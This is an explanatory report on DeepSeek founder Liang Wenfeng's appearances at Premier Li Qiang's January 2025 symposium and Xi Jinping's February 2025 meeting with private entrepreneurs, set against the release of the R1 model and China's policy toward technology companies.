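# Chinese leaders' meetings with AI founders after DeepSeek-R1

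## DeepSeek, its R1 model and how Chinese leaders consult business

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded it in 2023, and it became known worldwide in January 2025 with a model called R1. That winter Liang attended a symposium that Premier Li Qiang held in January and a February meeting between private entrepreneurs and Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party. DeepSeek's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, and observers have tried to infer from the two invitations what the leaders think of that aim.

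Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do, though some uses of the term require more than others. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, according to a Reuters profile on Fidelity's website, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The Chinese term, tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), can mean merely general-purpose AI. A frontier lab is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models near the best current level. DeepSeek does this whether or not it ever reaches AGI.

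### From hedge fund to AI lab

Liang, born in 1985, grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast. He entered Zhejiang University at 17, studied electronics and communication engineering, and received a master's degree in 2010, according to Fortune (2025). His thesis was on software that lets a cheap camera track a moving object. He then went into finance, opened a small investment firm in 2013, and two years later started High-Flyer with friends from university. High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, which uses mathematical models rather than human analysts to choose its trades. It ran its first AI-driven strategies in 2016 and was using AI for all its investing by 2017, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan, then roughly $15 billion.

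The fund also bought far more computing power than trading required. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), Liang's first public interview, describes two machines. The first cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The second, in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Chinese business press put the number of Chinese companies with more than 10,000 graphics processors at five or fewer. Liang told Yu that a few processors would have been enough for investing alone, and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do.

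The dates support this account. Liang made the purchase before ChatGPT was released and before the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so he was neither following a trend nor stockpiling because of a ban already in force. Acquaintances thought it was an odd hobby. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, quotes what one business partner told the Financial Times about the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster: "We thought this was only possible from giants like ByteDance and Alibaba."

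High-Flyer named its new AI organisation DeepSeek in May 2023, and the company was founded that July. Liang told Yu that venture capital investors wanted products and an early exit, while he wanted to do research, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself. According to a second interview, from July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company had no consumer app and its staff were mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities. Liang said that its goal was AGI and that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for it, though money never had been. The chip bans give such a company reasons to want friends in government even if it needs no government money.

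The Chinese industry already knew of DeepSeek before R1. In May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model at about 1 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), roughly a seventieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost to run. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response.

### What R1 did

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and in those steps it can check its work and start again. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 a few months earlier, but DeepSeek published its training method, which OpenAI had not done.

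The method starts from V3, a large language model that DeepSeek finished in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers first gave the base version of V3 problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple rule rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for the right format, and training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for that problem. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its attempts grew longer during training and it began to go back over its own steps. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

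This first version's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English partway through. DeepSeek therefore added rounds of training on readable examples and on general helpfulness to produce R1.

DeepSeek (2025) called R1's performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" in its announcement. That was fair for mathematics and programming. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, and the two were close in competitive programming. o1 led on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%, and by a wider margin on short factual questions, 47.0% to 30.1%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

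### Cost, open weights and the fall in US technology shares

The most widely repeated figure was a training cost of about $5.6 million. This was the cost of training V3, the model on which R1 was built, and it was calculated from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The further training that produced R1 cost $294,000 on the same rental assumption, bringing the total for both to less than $6 million.

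Both numbers are credible as the cost of a successful training run, but they are a poor guide to the cost of building a frontier lab. High-Flyer had spent well over $100 million on its second machine alone. Geopolitechs described the V3 figure as only a small part of the total and reported that the company was short of processors. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst cited by ChinaTalk, guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, compared with the 10,000 older ones it acknowledged.

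DeepSeek's public price was $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, according to VentureBeat.

R1 was also an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and sell it. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does not count R1 as truly open source. Still, researchers abroad could test DeepSeek's claims on their own machines, and foreign companies could use the model without sending data to China.

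R1 was a mixed success for a government that wants to depend less on foreign technology. A Chinese team with no returnees from abroad, as Liang had said of the group behind V2, had come close to the best American work using the H800, a less capable chip than those Nvidia's American customers could buy. This was good evidence of Chinese skill in designing and training models. But because the H800 is also an Nvidia chip, R1 gave no evidence that China could do without American hardware.

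The stock market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) put the loss at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Shares in electricity producers that had hoped to supply new data centres fell further than Nvidia's, with Constellation Energy losing 20.8% and Vistra 28.3%. Investors reasoned that if good models needed less computing, the industry might have ordered too many chips and too much power. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, called the selloff an overreaction, though he had an interest in saying so because his firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares.

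V3's cost had been public since December and R1 had been out for a week, but DeepSeek's popularity was new. By that Monday, its free app had just overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Li Qiang held his symposium before the crash and Xi Jinping held his meeting after it, so the crash could have influenced only Xi's guest list.

### Who decides in Beijing

In China the Communist Party has authority over the state. Xi Jinping has been the Party's general secretary since 2012, and he is also president and commander of the armed forces. He leads the Politburo Standing Committee, the group at the top of the Party that decides the most important questions. It had seven members in early 2025, and Li Qiang ranked second among them. As premier, Li heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversees the ministries and manages the economy day to day. Roughly speaking, Xi and the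 Party's central bodies set the direction, and Li's government turns it into budgets, targets and regulations. An invitation from Xi therefore carries more political weight than one from Li, which is more closely tied to routine economic policy.

Neither man handles AI companies day to day. Ministries and agencies do that work, and a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes how their influence has shifted. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the national AI plan of 2017. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, became the dominant regulator. After ChatGPT showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence. It was the second signatory of the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the Cyberspace Administration.

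The same history explains why Chinese businesspeople pay attention when a leader meets entrepreneurs. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York. Economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, a property crisis set in, and the government eased its pressure on technology companies. Businesspeople would have seen a friendly meeting with entrepreneurs in early 2025 as a sign of how safe private business was, even if nobody attending had worked on AI.

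### Symposiums and readouts

A symposium (zuotanhui, 座谈会) is a staged meeting at which Chinese leaders hear invited speakers and then give instructions or a speech. Leaders use it to collect views from outside the bureaucracy and to show the public that they do so. At his January 2025 symposium, the premier asked for comments on the draft government work report, as he does every year in the weeks before he delivers it to the national legislature in March. The report sets out the past year's results and the coming year's plans. Guests can suggest changes to the draft, which officials have already written, but they are not there to bargain over it.

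Some guests at such a meeting address the leader directly, and state media list these speakers by name. The other guests, who may be the majority at a large meeting, only listen. Being invited to listen shows little more than official approval, whereas being chosen to speak means that the organisers wanted the leader to hear from that person, or at least wanted the public to know that he had.

The public learns about these meetings mostly from the readout, the official summary that state media publish. The readout of the January symposium, which Geopolitechs translated from state broadcaster CCTV's evening news, is typical. It opens with Li Qiang's Party and state titles and the purpose of the meeting. It names nine speakers, including Liang, and condenses everything they said into two sentences, in which they praise the past year's achievements and offer views on the country's development.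 The premier's remarks fill most of the remaining space. Near the end, it names one official who attended, Wu Zhenglong.

The readout does not attribute opinions to individual speakers. It records no disagreement, and it does not explain why the organisers chose these nine people or show whether anything they said changed the draft. Readers cannot tell from it whether Liang talked to the premier about AGI, chips or the price of electricity.

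Readouts support only limited inferences, but they still have some value. Officials choose the wording of a leader's remarks with care, so a recurring theme is good evidence of what the leadership wants people to hear. The list of names is also solid evidence, because someone chose it. Omissions are harder to interpret because the text is so short, and readouts do not include the leaders' private reasons for wanting a particular founder in the room.

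The Carnegie Endowment counts the invitations to AI pioneers as one sign that R1 gave China's leaders new confidence. But a leader could easily be confident that Chinese companies can compete with American ones without believing that they will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines able to do most human intellectual work. It is therefore unclear from the invitations whether China's leaders believe in AGI or only had other uses for a company whose founder does.

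## Liang Wenfeng at Premier Li Qiang's symposium, January 2025

Li Qiang held the symposium Liang attended on the afternoon of 20 January 2025 in Zhongnanhai, the Beijing compound where China's leaders work. It was part of an annual round of consultations, and Li wanted comments on the draft government work report, due on 5 March. Ministries and regional governments were also commenting on the draft. The next day Li held a second symposium on it with China's small non-Communist parties, the national business federation and people without party affiliation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report* (2025).

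### What Li Qiang said

The premier talked mostly about the economy. In the English readout, CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), he warned of growing uncertainty abroad and said that China would get through it because of its strengths in institutions, markets, industry and talent. He called for a more proactive fiscal policy, a moderately loose monetary policy, further reform and better living standards. He said scientific and technological innovation should move the economy from old sources of growth to new ones. He asked the guests to work hard in their own fields, report what the public was thinking and submit more policy proposals. He did not mention AI in this readout or in the Chinese one that Geopolitechs translated.

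The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, included a little more on technology in its front-page report the next morning. RFA's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) quotes the report, in which Li urges the country to "concentrate on breakthroughs in key core technologies and cutting-edge technologies". Chinese officials use "key core technologies" to mean technologies the country still has to buy from abroad, above all advanced chips.

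Li's call for technological breakthroughs was a change from the year before. According to the readout in Science and Technology Daily (2024), he spoke at the January 2024 symposium about fiscal and monetary policy, reform, a unified national market and household demand, but did not call for breakthroughs. His description of monetary policy also changed, from "prudent" in 2024 to "moderately loose" in 2025, and no guest at the symposium could have caused that. In both cases, Li was most likely repeating priorities the leadership had already agreed on.

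The 2025 meeting was not especially grand either. In 2024, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, had joined Li. The only other official named in 2025 was Wu Zhenglong, secretary-general of the State Council, who had also attended in 2024.

### Nine speakers, one from a large-model company

The readout lists the speakers by name only. Geopolitechs and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* worked out who they were. The table keeps the readout's order.

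| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Zhang Hui | Dean of the School of Economics, Peking University |
| Ren Shaobo | Party secretary, Zhejiang University |
| Liu Jun | Senior executive, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder, DeepSeek |
| Wei Hongxing | Chairman, AUBO Robotics |
| Chen Xuedong | Member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering; a robotics expert, according to both newsletters |
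| Chen Hongyan | Deputy director, National Library; specialist in the preservation of old books |
| Du Bin | Deputy director, Peking Union Medical College Hospital |
| Zou Jingyuan | Gymnast, world champion and Olympic medallist |

Geopolitechs identifies Zhang Hui as an executive director of the Bank of China, while ChinaTalk identifies him as the Peking University dean. ChinaTalk is almost certainly right. The readout lists the attendees as experts, entrepreneurs and representatives of education, science, culture, health and sport, and their names appear in roughly that order, except for Ren, who is from a university. Zhang comes first, as an outside expert would, whereas a banker would more likely have appeared next to Liu Jun. Academic economists also regularly attend such meetings. PKU BiMBA's *Prof. Huang Yiping Attends Premier’s Symposium* (2023) describes another Peking University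 economist advising Li in October 2023. Zhang Hui is a common name, and Geopolitechs probably matched it to the wrong man.

The same sequence places Liang among the business guests, between a state banker and a robot manufacturer. If that reading of the list is correct, the organisers invited him as an entrepreneur and chose someone else to represent science.

Officials have chosen speakers for these symposiums by sector for years. In January 2018 Li Qiang's predecessor, Li Keqiang, also heard nine people, from education, technology, culture, health, sport and the grassroots, according to China's State Council (2018). In January 2024 there were eight speakers, including the swimmer Zhang Yufei and Robin Li, founder of the search company Baidu. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) lists much the same sectors for January 2026, when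 Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, attended. The organisers seem to look for one prominent person in each field, preferably someone with a recent success, so Liang's presence alone is not evidence of a policy on AGI.

The organisers chose Liang, the head of a research company that few people outside the industry knew, over the chief executives of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which all had large models and far more customers. ChinaTalk took this as political recognition of DeepSeek's importance to Chinese AI, which seems fair. The newsletter also quotes a Chinese reporter who saw the television pictures and thought Liang could pass for a student representative.

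The case that the organisers chose Liang for his views on AGI is weaker. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had spoken to the same premier a year earlier, and the two founders disagreed about whether China should attempt frontier research. Robin Li said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that its companies should concentrate on commercial uses of existing models, according to *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, a Reuters profile in Business Recorder. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that what separated it from American AI was originality. A government looking for companies that aimed to build AGI would probably not have started with Baidu.

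Robotics was at least as well represented at the symposium as large models. ChinaTalk called it the only other industry to get special attention and counted two robotics speakers, while Liang was the only speaker for large models. Robots fit easily into an industrial policy built on manufacturing, and people can want more of them without believing in AGI.

The government also made no effort that day to publicize Liang's attendance to foreigners. The English readout leaves out all nine names, including his.

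### The release of R1 on the same day

Liang had DeepSeek release R1 at around noon on 20 January and then left for Zhongnanhai, according to Geopolitechs. His invitation must have come before the release, because the organisers needed time to choose nine speakers and agree the list, and the speakers needed time to prepare comments on the draft. Liang was almost certainly already in Beijing when R1 came out, since DeepSeek's offices are in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

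No published report says when Liang was invited. The invitation probably went out days or weeks before the symposium, and so was probably based on DeepSeek's work before R1. DeepSeek had already released V3, and V2 had set off a price war in 2024. According to Geopolitechs, OpenAI had also suggested in December that DeepSeek was only about six months behind it in research. Ren Shaobo represented Liang's old university at the symposium, though no report connects the two invitations.

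DeepSeek may instead have told officials that a strong new model was coming, or it may have picked the release date to suit the meeting. There is no evidence for either explanation of the coincidence.

DeepSeek became famous worldwide a week after the symposium, too late to explain the invitation. Much of the foreign commentary was written even later and wrongly uses that fame to explain the invitation. Business Recorder, for instance, treats the invitation as recognition that DeepSeek might upend the global AI order in China's favour. Hardly anyone was saying that about DeepSeek on 20 January, and officials had chosen the guests before then.

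RFA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, went further and presented the symposium as one of several signs of close ties between DeepSeek and the Party. Its other main evidence was that the authorities had listed High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. RFA took this status, which brings tax breaks and access to research subsidies, as a sign of support from the highest level of government. The status doesn't justify that inference, because several hundred thousand Chinese companies have it.

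### What Liang told the premier

Journalists were not in the room, and the readout attributes nothing to individual speakers.

In late January, The Wall Street Journal (2025) published the only substantive account. It reported that Liang told the premier that American export restrictions on advanced chips were still a bottleneck for Chinese companies trying to catch up. The account relies on unnamed sources, and no participant has publicly confirmed it.

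It is still plausible, because Liang had made the same complaint publicly in his July 2024 interview. That match is only limited support, since anyone who had read the interview could have guessed what he would say. The subject was not taboo either, as RFA noted that the state-backed news site The Paper repeated the complaint on 22 January, two days after the symposium.

The format of the meeting gives a little more indication of what Liang may have said. Guests normally speak about their own line of work, and official reports have sometimes included their requests. In 2018 China's State Council recorded that Dou Xiankang, the president of Wuhan University in central China, wanted more support for high-level universities in the country's central and western regions. It would be similarly natural for the founder of an AI lab to bring up chips.

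The report, even if accurate, reveals very little about AGI. A company that trains large models needs chips whether it hopes to match human intelligence or to sell a better chatbot. Li could also have taken the complaint as another argument for self-reliance, the policy of reducing China's dependence on foreign technology. No official or leaked account of the meeting describes Liang raising AGI with the premier.

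### AI in the March 2025 government work report

Li delivered the finished *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2025) to the legislature six weeks later. In it, he first mentions AI in the review of the past year, listing it with integrated circuits and quantum technology among the fields with new achievements. He then promises a mechanism to increase funding for four "industries of the future": biomanufacturing, quantum technology, embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot) and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

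The longest passage on AI is in the part on the digital economy. It continues the AI Plus initiative, a programme to spread AI through the rest of the economy by combining it with China's manufacturing strengths and large domestic market. The government promises to support the wide use of large models and to develop connected electric cars, phones, computers, robots and factory equipment that contain AI. It also promises to improve the distribution of computing resources across the country and make more data available.

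None of these passages mentions AGI, and their Chinese text does not use tongyong rengong zhineng, even in its weaker sense. The passages set no target for what Chinese models should be able to do and no budget for building them. They present large models as a tool for other industries, which is much closer to what Robin Li recommended in 2023 than to what Liang says he is trying to do.

A passage on science comes closer to Liang's work. In it, the government promises to mobilise resources nationwide for breakthroughs in core technologies and for research on "frontier and disruptive technologies", and to give companies a part in national decisions on science and technology. The passage does not name AI. Officials could use it to fund a great deal of research on AGI, but also on other fields such as nuclear fusion.

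Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the group that drafted the report, explained the priorities afterwards. According to the summary in China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*, he wanted models for specialised uses in industry, farming and services, and large demonstration projects in fields such as education and healthcare. He warned that too many separate private deployments would fragment the market. He also spoke of advancing key AI technologies, improving computing infrastructure and giving more support to young AI researchers. These last priorities would have suited DeepSeek, but they came after a long list of applications.

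There is no sign that Liang changed the report. AI Plus had first appeared in the 2024 report, a year before he met the premier. The final 2025 report mentions large models and robots, and people from both fields spoke at the symposium, but the draft came first, and officials probably chose speakers from industries already prioritised in it. Outsiders cannot check whether the draft changed after the symposium, because the State Council does not publish the January version.

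If Liang did complain about chips, the AI passages contain no direct answer. Improving the distribution of computing resources concerns where China puts its data centres and how it uses them, and would not get DeepSeek more of the processors it was short of. The general promise of breakthroughs in core technologies would cover Chinese-made chips, but Li had used almost the same words at the symposium, and they were already standard policy language.

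Chen did mention one effect that was new that winter, saying AI was partly why investors around the world were reassessing what Chinese assets were worth.

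## Liang Wenfeng at Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs, February 2025

On the morning of Monday 17 February 2025, three weeks after the fall in Nvidia's shares, Xi Jinping held a symposium in Beijing with a group of private entrepreneurs. Liang, who had spoken at the premier's symposium there four weeks earlier, attended this one to listen. Such an event was much rarer than the premier's, as Xi had not held a symposium for private business alone since November 2018.

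Four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended: Xi, Li Qiang, Wang Huning and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Wang presided, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), though many press reports describe Xi as the chair. Wang is the Party's leading ideologist and chairs the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that gives seats to business owners, academics and others outside government. Ding heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that coordinates science policy.

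Two of the lower-ranking officials in the readout have jobs that indicate what kind of meeting it was. Shi Taifeng runs the United Front Work Department, which manages the Party's relations with influential outsiders, including businesspeople. Li Shulei runs the propaganda department. In *Xi's Hard Tech Avengers*, Wang and Ottinger attribute Li's presence to such events being more about messaging than substance.

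### Speakers and listeners

Six entrepreneurs addressed Xi:

- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips
- Wang Chuanfu of the electric car maker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the farming and animal feed group New Hope
- Yu Renrong of the chip designer Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars

Wenxuecity (2025) noted that state media did not report what any of the speakers proposed. Early press reports also caused some confusion about who spoke. Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) listed Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, among the people Xi listened to, but he is not one of the six speakers named in the readout.

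Liang did not speak at the meeting. Television footage showed him in the front row, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Other guests in that row included Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent and Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) describes how Chinese commentators studied the same footage and drew up seating charts to judge which companies the leadership favoured.

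Nobody has explained why Liang spoke to Premier Li Qiang in January but not to Xi in February. The speaking slot may have gone to someone else because Li had already heard from him. The subject may also have suited him badly, since Xi wanted to hear about private companies' problems, such as unpaid bills and expensive loans, and DeepSeek had few customers and relied on High-Flyer for funding.

State media did little to draw attention to Liang. Xinhua named only the speakers. CCTV News' *正泰集团、宁德时代、比亚迪董事长出席民营企业座谈会* (2025) published what it called an incomplete list of 11 guests, which included Jack Ma but not Liang. Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster's parent group, confirmed that Liang had attended, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. The broadcaster's English-language service then profiled the best-known guests in *Who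 are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?* (Guo, 2025), which described DeepSeek as a specialist in "AI-driven data analysis and search technologies" and called its new model "DeepSeek-1" instead of DeepSeek-R1. The error suggests that the outlet was not under instructions to promote DeepSeek's AGI mission.

At least one of the six speakers believes in AGI. Wang Xingxing of Unitree told a panel in 2024 that embodied AI was the only way to reach it, and that large language models understood too little of the physical world. He expected AGI to come from robotics companies, according to Wang and Ottinger. If he said any of this to Xi, he was arguing for AGI but against DeepSeek's way of pursuing it.

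### What Xi said

Xi spoke about the private sector as a whole. He said that the Party's basic policies towards it "cannot and will not be changed", and that the sector's difficulties were local and temporary and could be overcome. He spent the rest of the speech listing promises and then demands.

Most of the promises addressed familiar complaints. Xi said that officials would remove barriers to markets, open more infrastructure projects to private bidders, make loans cheaper and easier to get, and pay the bills that governments and state companies owed private suppliers. He said officials would also stop arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures of property.

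In return, Xi asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic, keep to their main business, innovate, obey the law, train successors, treat workers well and give to charity. He also warned that any company that broke the law would be investigated, whatever its ownership.

The readout does not mention AI. In August 2025, Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a fuller text, which it called the main part of the speech. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translates that text, which does not mention AI either. Xi comes closest when he lists, among the sector's problems, that a new technological and industrial revolution is hitting some traditional private companies hard. He may have discussed AI in the parts Qiushi left out, or in conversation with the speakers. But neither of the two edited texts, published six months apart, mentions it,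 so the leadership evidently did not want the public to remember the meeting as one about AI.

The August text contains one promise that matters to a company like DeepSeek and is not in the February readout. Xi said the state should support capable private companies in leading national research projects and open more of its large research facilities to them. In principle, this could give an AI lab access to public money and perhaps to state computing centres. But the promise covers capable companies in any field, and Xi made it in passing while discussing market access.

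### The campaign against technology companies

Xi had to reassure entrepreneurs because of his government's campaign against them, which began with Jack Ma in 2020. That October, Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality, and he criticised regulators for holding back innovation. Days later, the authorities stopped the listing of Ant Group, which he controlled. Ant had hoped to raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. BBC Chinese (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi himself ordered the listing stopped.

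The campaign then spread well beyond Ma's companies. Besides Alibaba and Didi, the authorities targeted online finance, video games and private tutoring, where new rules in July 2021 ended most of the industry. They restricted borrowing by property developers in the same period. Officials had real concerns about monopoly, debt and the cost of raising children, but the speed of the changes frightened investors, since a legal and admired company could lose its business within a month.

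Ma himself almost disappeared from public view. He lived for a long time in Japan and stayed away from mainland China for more than a year, and other entrepreneurs treated his movements as a measure of their own safety. Reuters, cited by BBC Chinese, reported that Li Qiang understood this and asked Ma to come home, hoping his return would restore confidence. Ma reappeared in Hangzhou in March 2023. By then he had given up control of Ant, which was fined more than 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) that summer.

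For most observers, Jack Ma's presence was the main news of the 17 February meeting, well ahead of Liang's. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters that it showed regulators' concerns about Alibaba were largely settled. Gordon notes that officials had in practice stopped the campaign years earlier. The meeting added a public sign that it was over from Xi, who had started it.

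### A weak economy and new tariffs

The government also needed private companies to invest and hire. They make up 92% of businesses in China and account for over 60% of GDP and over 80% of urban jobs, according to *Xi stresses support for private sector* (Mo, 2025). Households were spending less than expected after the pandemic, partly because their homes had lost value, so growth depended heavily on exports.

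Exports were now at risk too. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and had already put a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods and a further 25% on steel and aluminium from every country. In a note that Gordon quotes, Larry Hu, chief China economist at the bank Macquarie, linked Beijing's increasingly pro-business stance to the approach of a second trade war.

American limits on technology were another reason. Christopher Beddor, a China analyst quoted by Shepparton News, called the meeting "a tacit acknowledgement" that the government needed private companies for its technological rivalry with the United States. The guest list supports his view, since five of the six speakers ran what RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, calls hard tech companies, which make things such as chips, batteries and robots.

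DeepSeek also contributed to the timing through the stock market. Chinese technology shares had been rising since January, and Goldman Sachs, quoted by Bloomberg, attributed part of the rise to R1. By the day after the meeting, the Hang Seng Tech Index of Chinese technology companies had gained 28% since the start of the year. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* argues that Xi wanted to use this good news to raise confidence more widely. This seems right, and it would explain why Liang was invited, whatever Xi thought of AGI.

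The organisers had enough time to add Liang in response to R1's success. Reuters reported on 14 February, three days before the meeting, that Jack Ma would attend, so at least part of the guest list existed by then. This first leak came more than two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. But Liang had also been selected to meet the premier in January, before he was famous, so he could already have been on a list.

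### The meeting of November 2018

Xi had held this kind of meeting once before, in similar circumstances. Trump's first trade war had begun in 2018, and two large private groups, Anbang and HNA, were in serious financial trouble. In September 2018 the commentator Wu Xiaoping argued in an article that the private sector had finished its job of helping the state economy grow and should gradually withdraw. The article alarmed business owners, who could not tell whether it reflected official thinking.

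On 1 November 2018 Xi met more than 50 entrepreneurs at the Great Hall of the People, heard ten of them speak and rejected Wu's argument outright. He called private entrepreneurs "our own people", a phrase that officials repeated for years. He also promised lower taxes, easier loans, fair competition and protection for entrepreneurs' personal safety and property. Xi repeated much of this in his 2025 speech.

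The earlier promises had mixed results. The government cut value-added tax in 2019 and issued a 28-point policy for private companies. But BBC Chinese reports that the main complaints got worse after the earlier meeting: state investors taking over private companies, unpredictable regulation and unequal treatment. At another symposium in July 2020, which also included state-owned and foreign companies, Xi urged business leaders to be confident. The authorities stopped Ant's listing less than four months later. Entrepreneurs in 2025 could reasonably take a friendly meeting as evidence of Xi's current priorities, but not as a guarantee.

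The most visible change from 2018 was in the guests. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* quotes Zhang Jun, chief economist at China Galaxy Securities, as saying that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share this time. The ten speakers in 2018 included people from software, medicine and cybersecurity, so BBC Chinese slightly overstates the change when it says that most of them came from traditional industries. Ren Zhengfei is a clearer example. He did not attend in 2018, but was listed first among the speakers in 2025, after years of American sanctions on Huawei.

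The 2025 meeting was also smaller, with 31 entrepreneurs by RIETI's count, including five born after 1980. No property developers attended, although property had been one of the largest parts of the private economy. The food producers New Hope, Feihe (infant formula) and Muyuan (pig farming) were all represented. Their inclusion reflects a broad idea of national self-reliance, in which AI is one of several parts.

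### Court cases and a new law

On the same day, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases in which judges had protected companies against defamation. Such cases guide lower courts, and these six covered technology companies, lenders and traditional industries. Also that day, a committee under Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, proposed holding a second reading of the draft Private Economy Promotion Law at a session starting on 24 February. Geopolitechs interprets both steps as support for the symposium, which is likely given the timing.

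The law, the more important of the two, is China's first basic law on the private sector. It gives private companies equal legal status with state-owned ones and covers competition, financing and the protection of rights. Legislators put it on their agenda in December 2023, gave it a first reading in December 2024, a month before R1's release, and passed it in spring 2025. The main policy that accompanied the meeting was therefore not a response to DeepSeek, and neither the law nor the court cases were specific to AI.

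Claus Soong of MERICS, a German research institute on China, doubted that this would be enough. He told BBC Chinese that the authorities were still tightening control over the economy and putting security first, while innovation tended to come from private companies. You Chuanman, a law lecturer in Singapore, called the meeting the strongest signal China could send to raise confidence, though he described it to Bloomberg as an "enabling policy" and not a complete reversal.

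### Which AI companies were there

Press accounts of the meeting list different sets of attendees, and none is complete. The table combines these lists for the companies most relevant to AI.

| Company | Work in AI | At the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Large models | Liang Wenfeng attended |
| Alibaba | Large models, cloud computing | Jack Ma attended |
| Tencent | Large models, apps | Pony Ma attended |
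| Huawei | AI chips | Ren Zhengfei spoke |
| Unitree | Robots | Wang Xingxing spoke |
| Baidu | Large models, search | Robin Li absent |
| ByteDance | Large models, apps | No one named |
| Zhipu | Large models | No one named |
| Moonshot | Large models | No one named |
| MiniMax | Large models | No one named |

Baidu's absence attracted the most attention. Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector's Role in Rare Meeting with Business Titans* (2025) reports that Baidu's shares fell by 7%, reducing its market value by $2.4 billion. Shares in the online retailer JD.com, whose founder was also absent, fell by 3.6%. Investors seem to have read the guest list as a list of favoured companies, but they also had another reason to sell Baidu. Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* notes that Baidu had announced that Monday that it would add DeepSeek's model to its search engine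 alongside its own. This may have suggested that Baidu had limited confidence in its own model. Alibaba's shares also fell slightly that day, even though Ma was in the front row.

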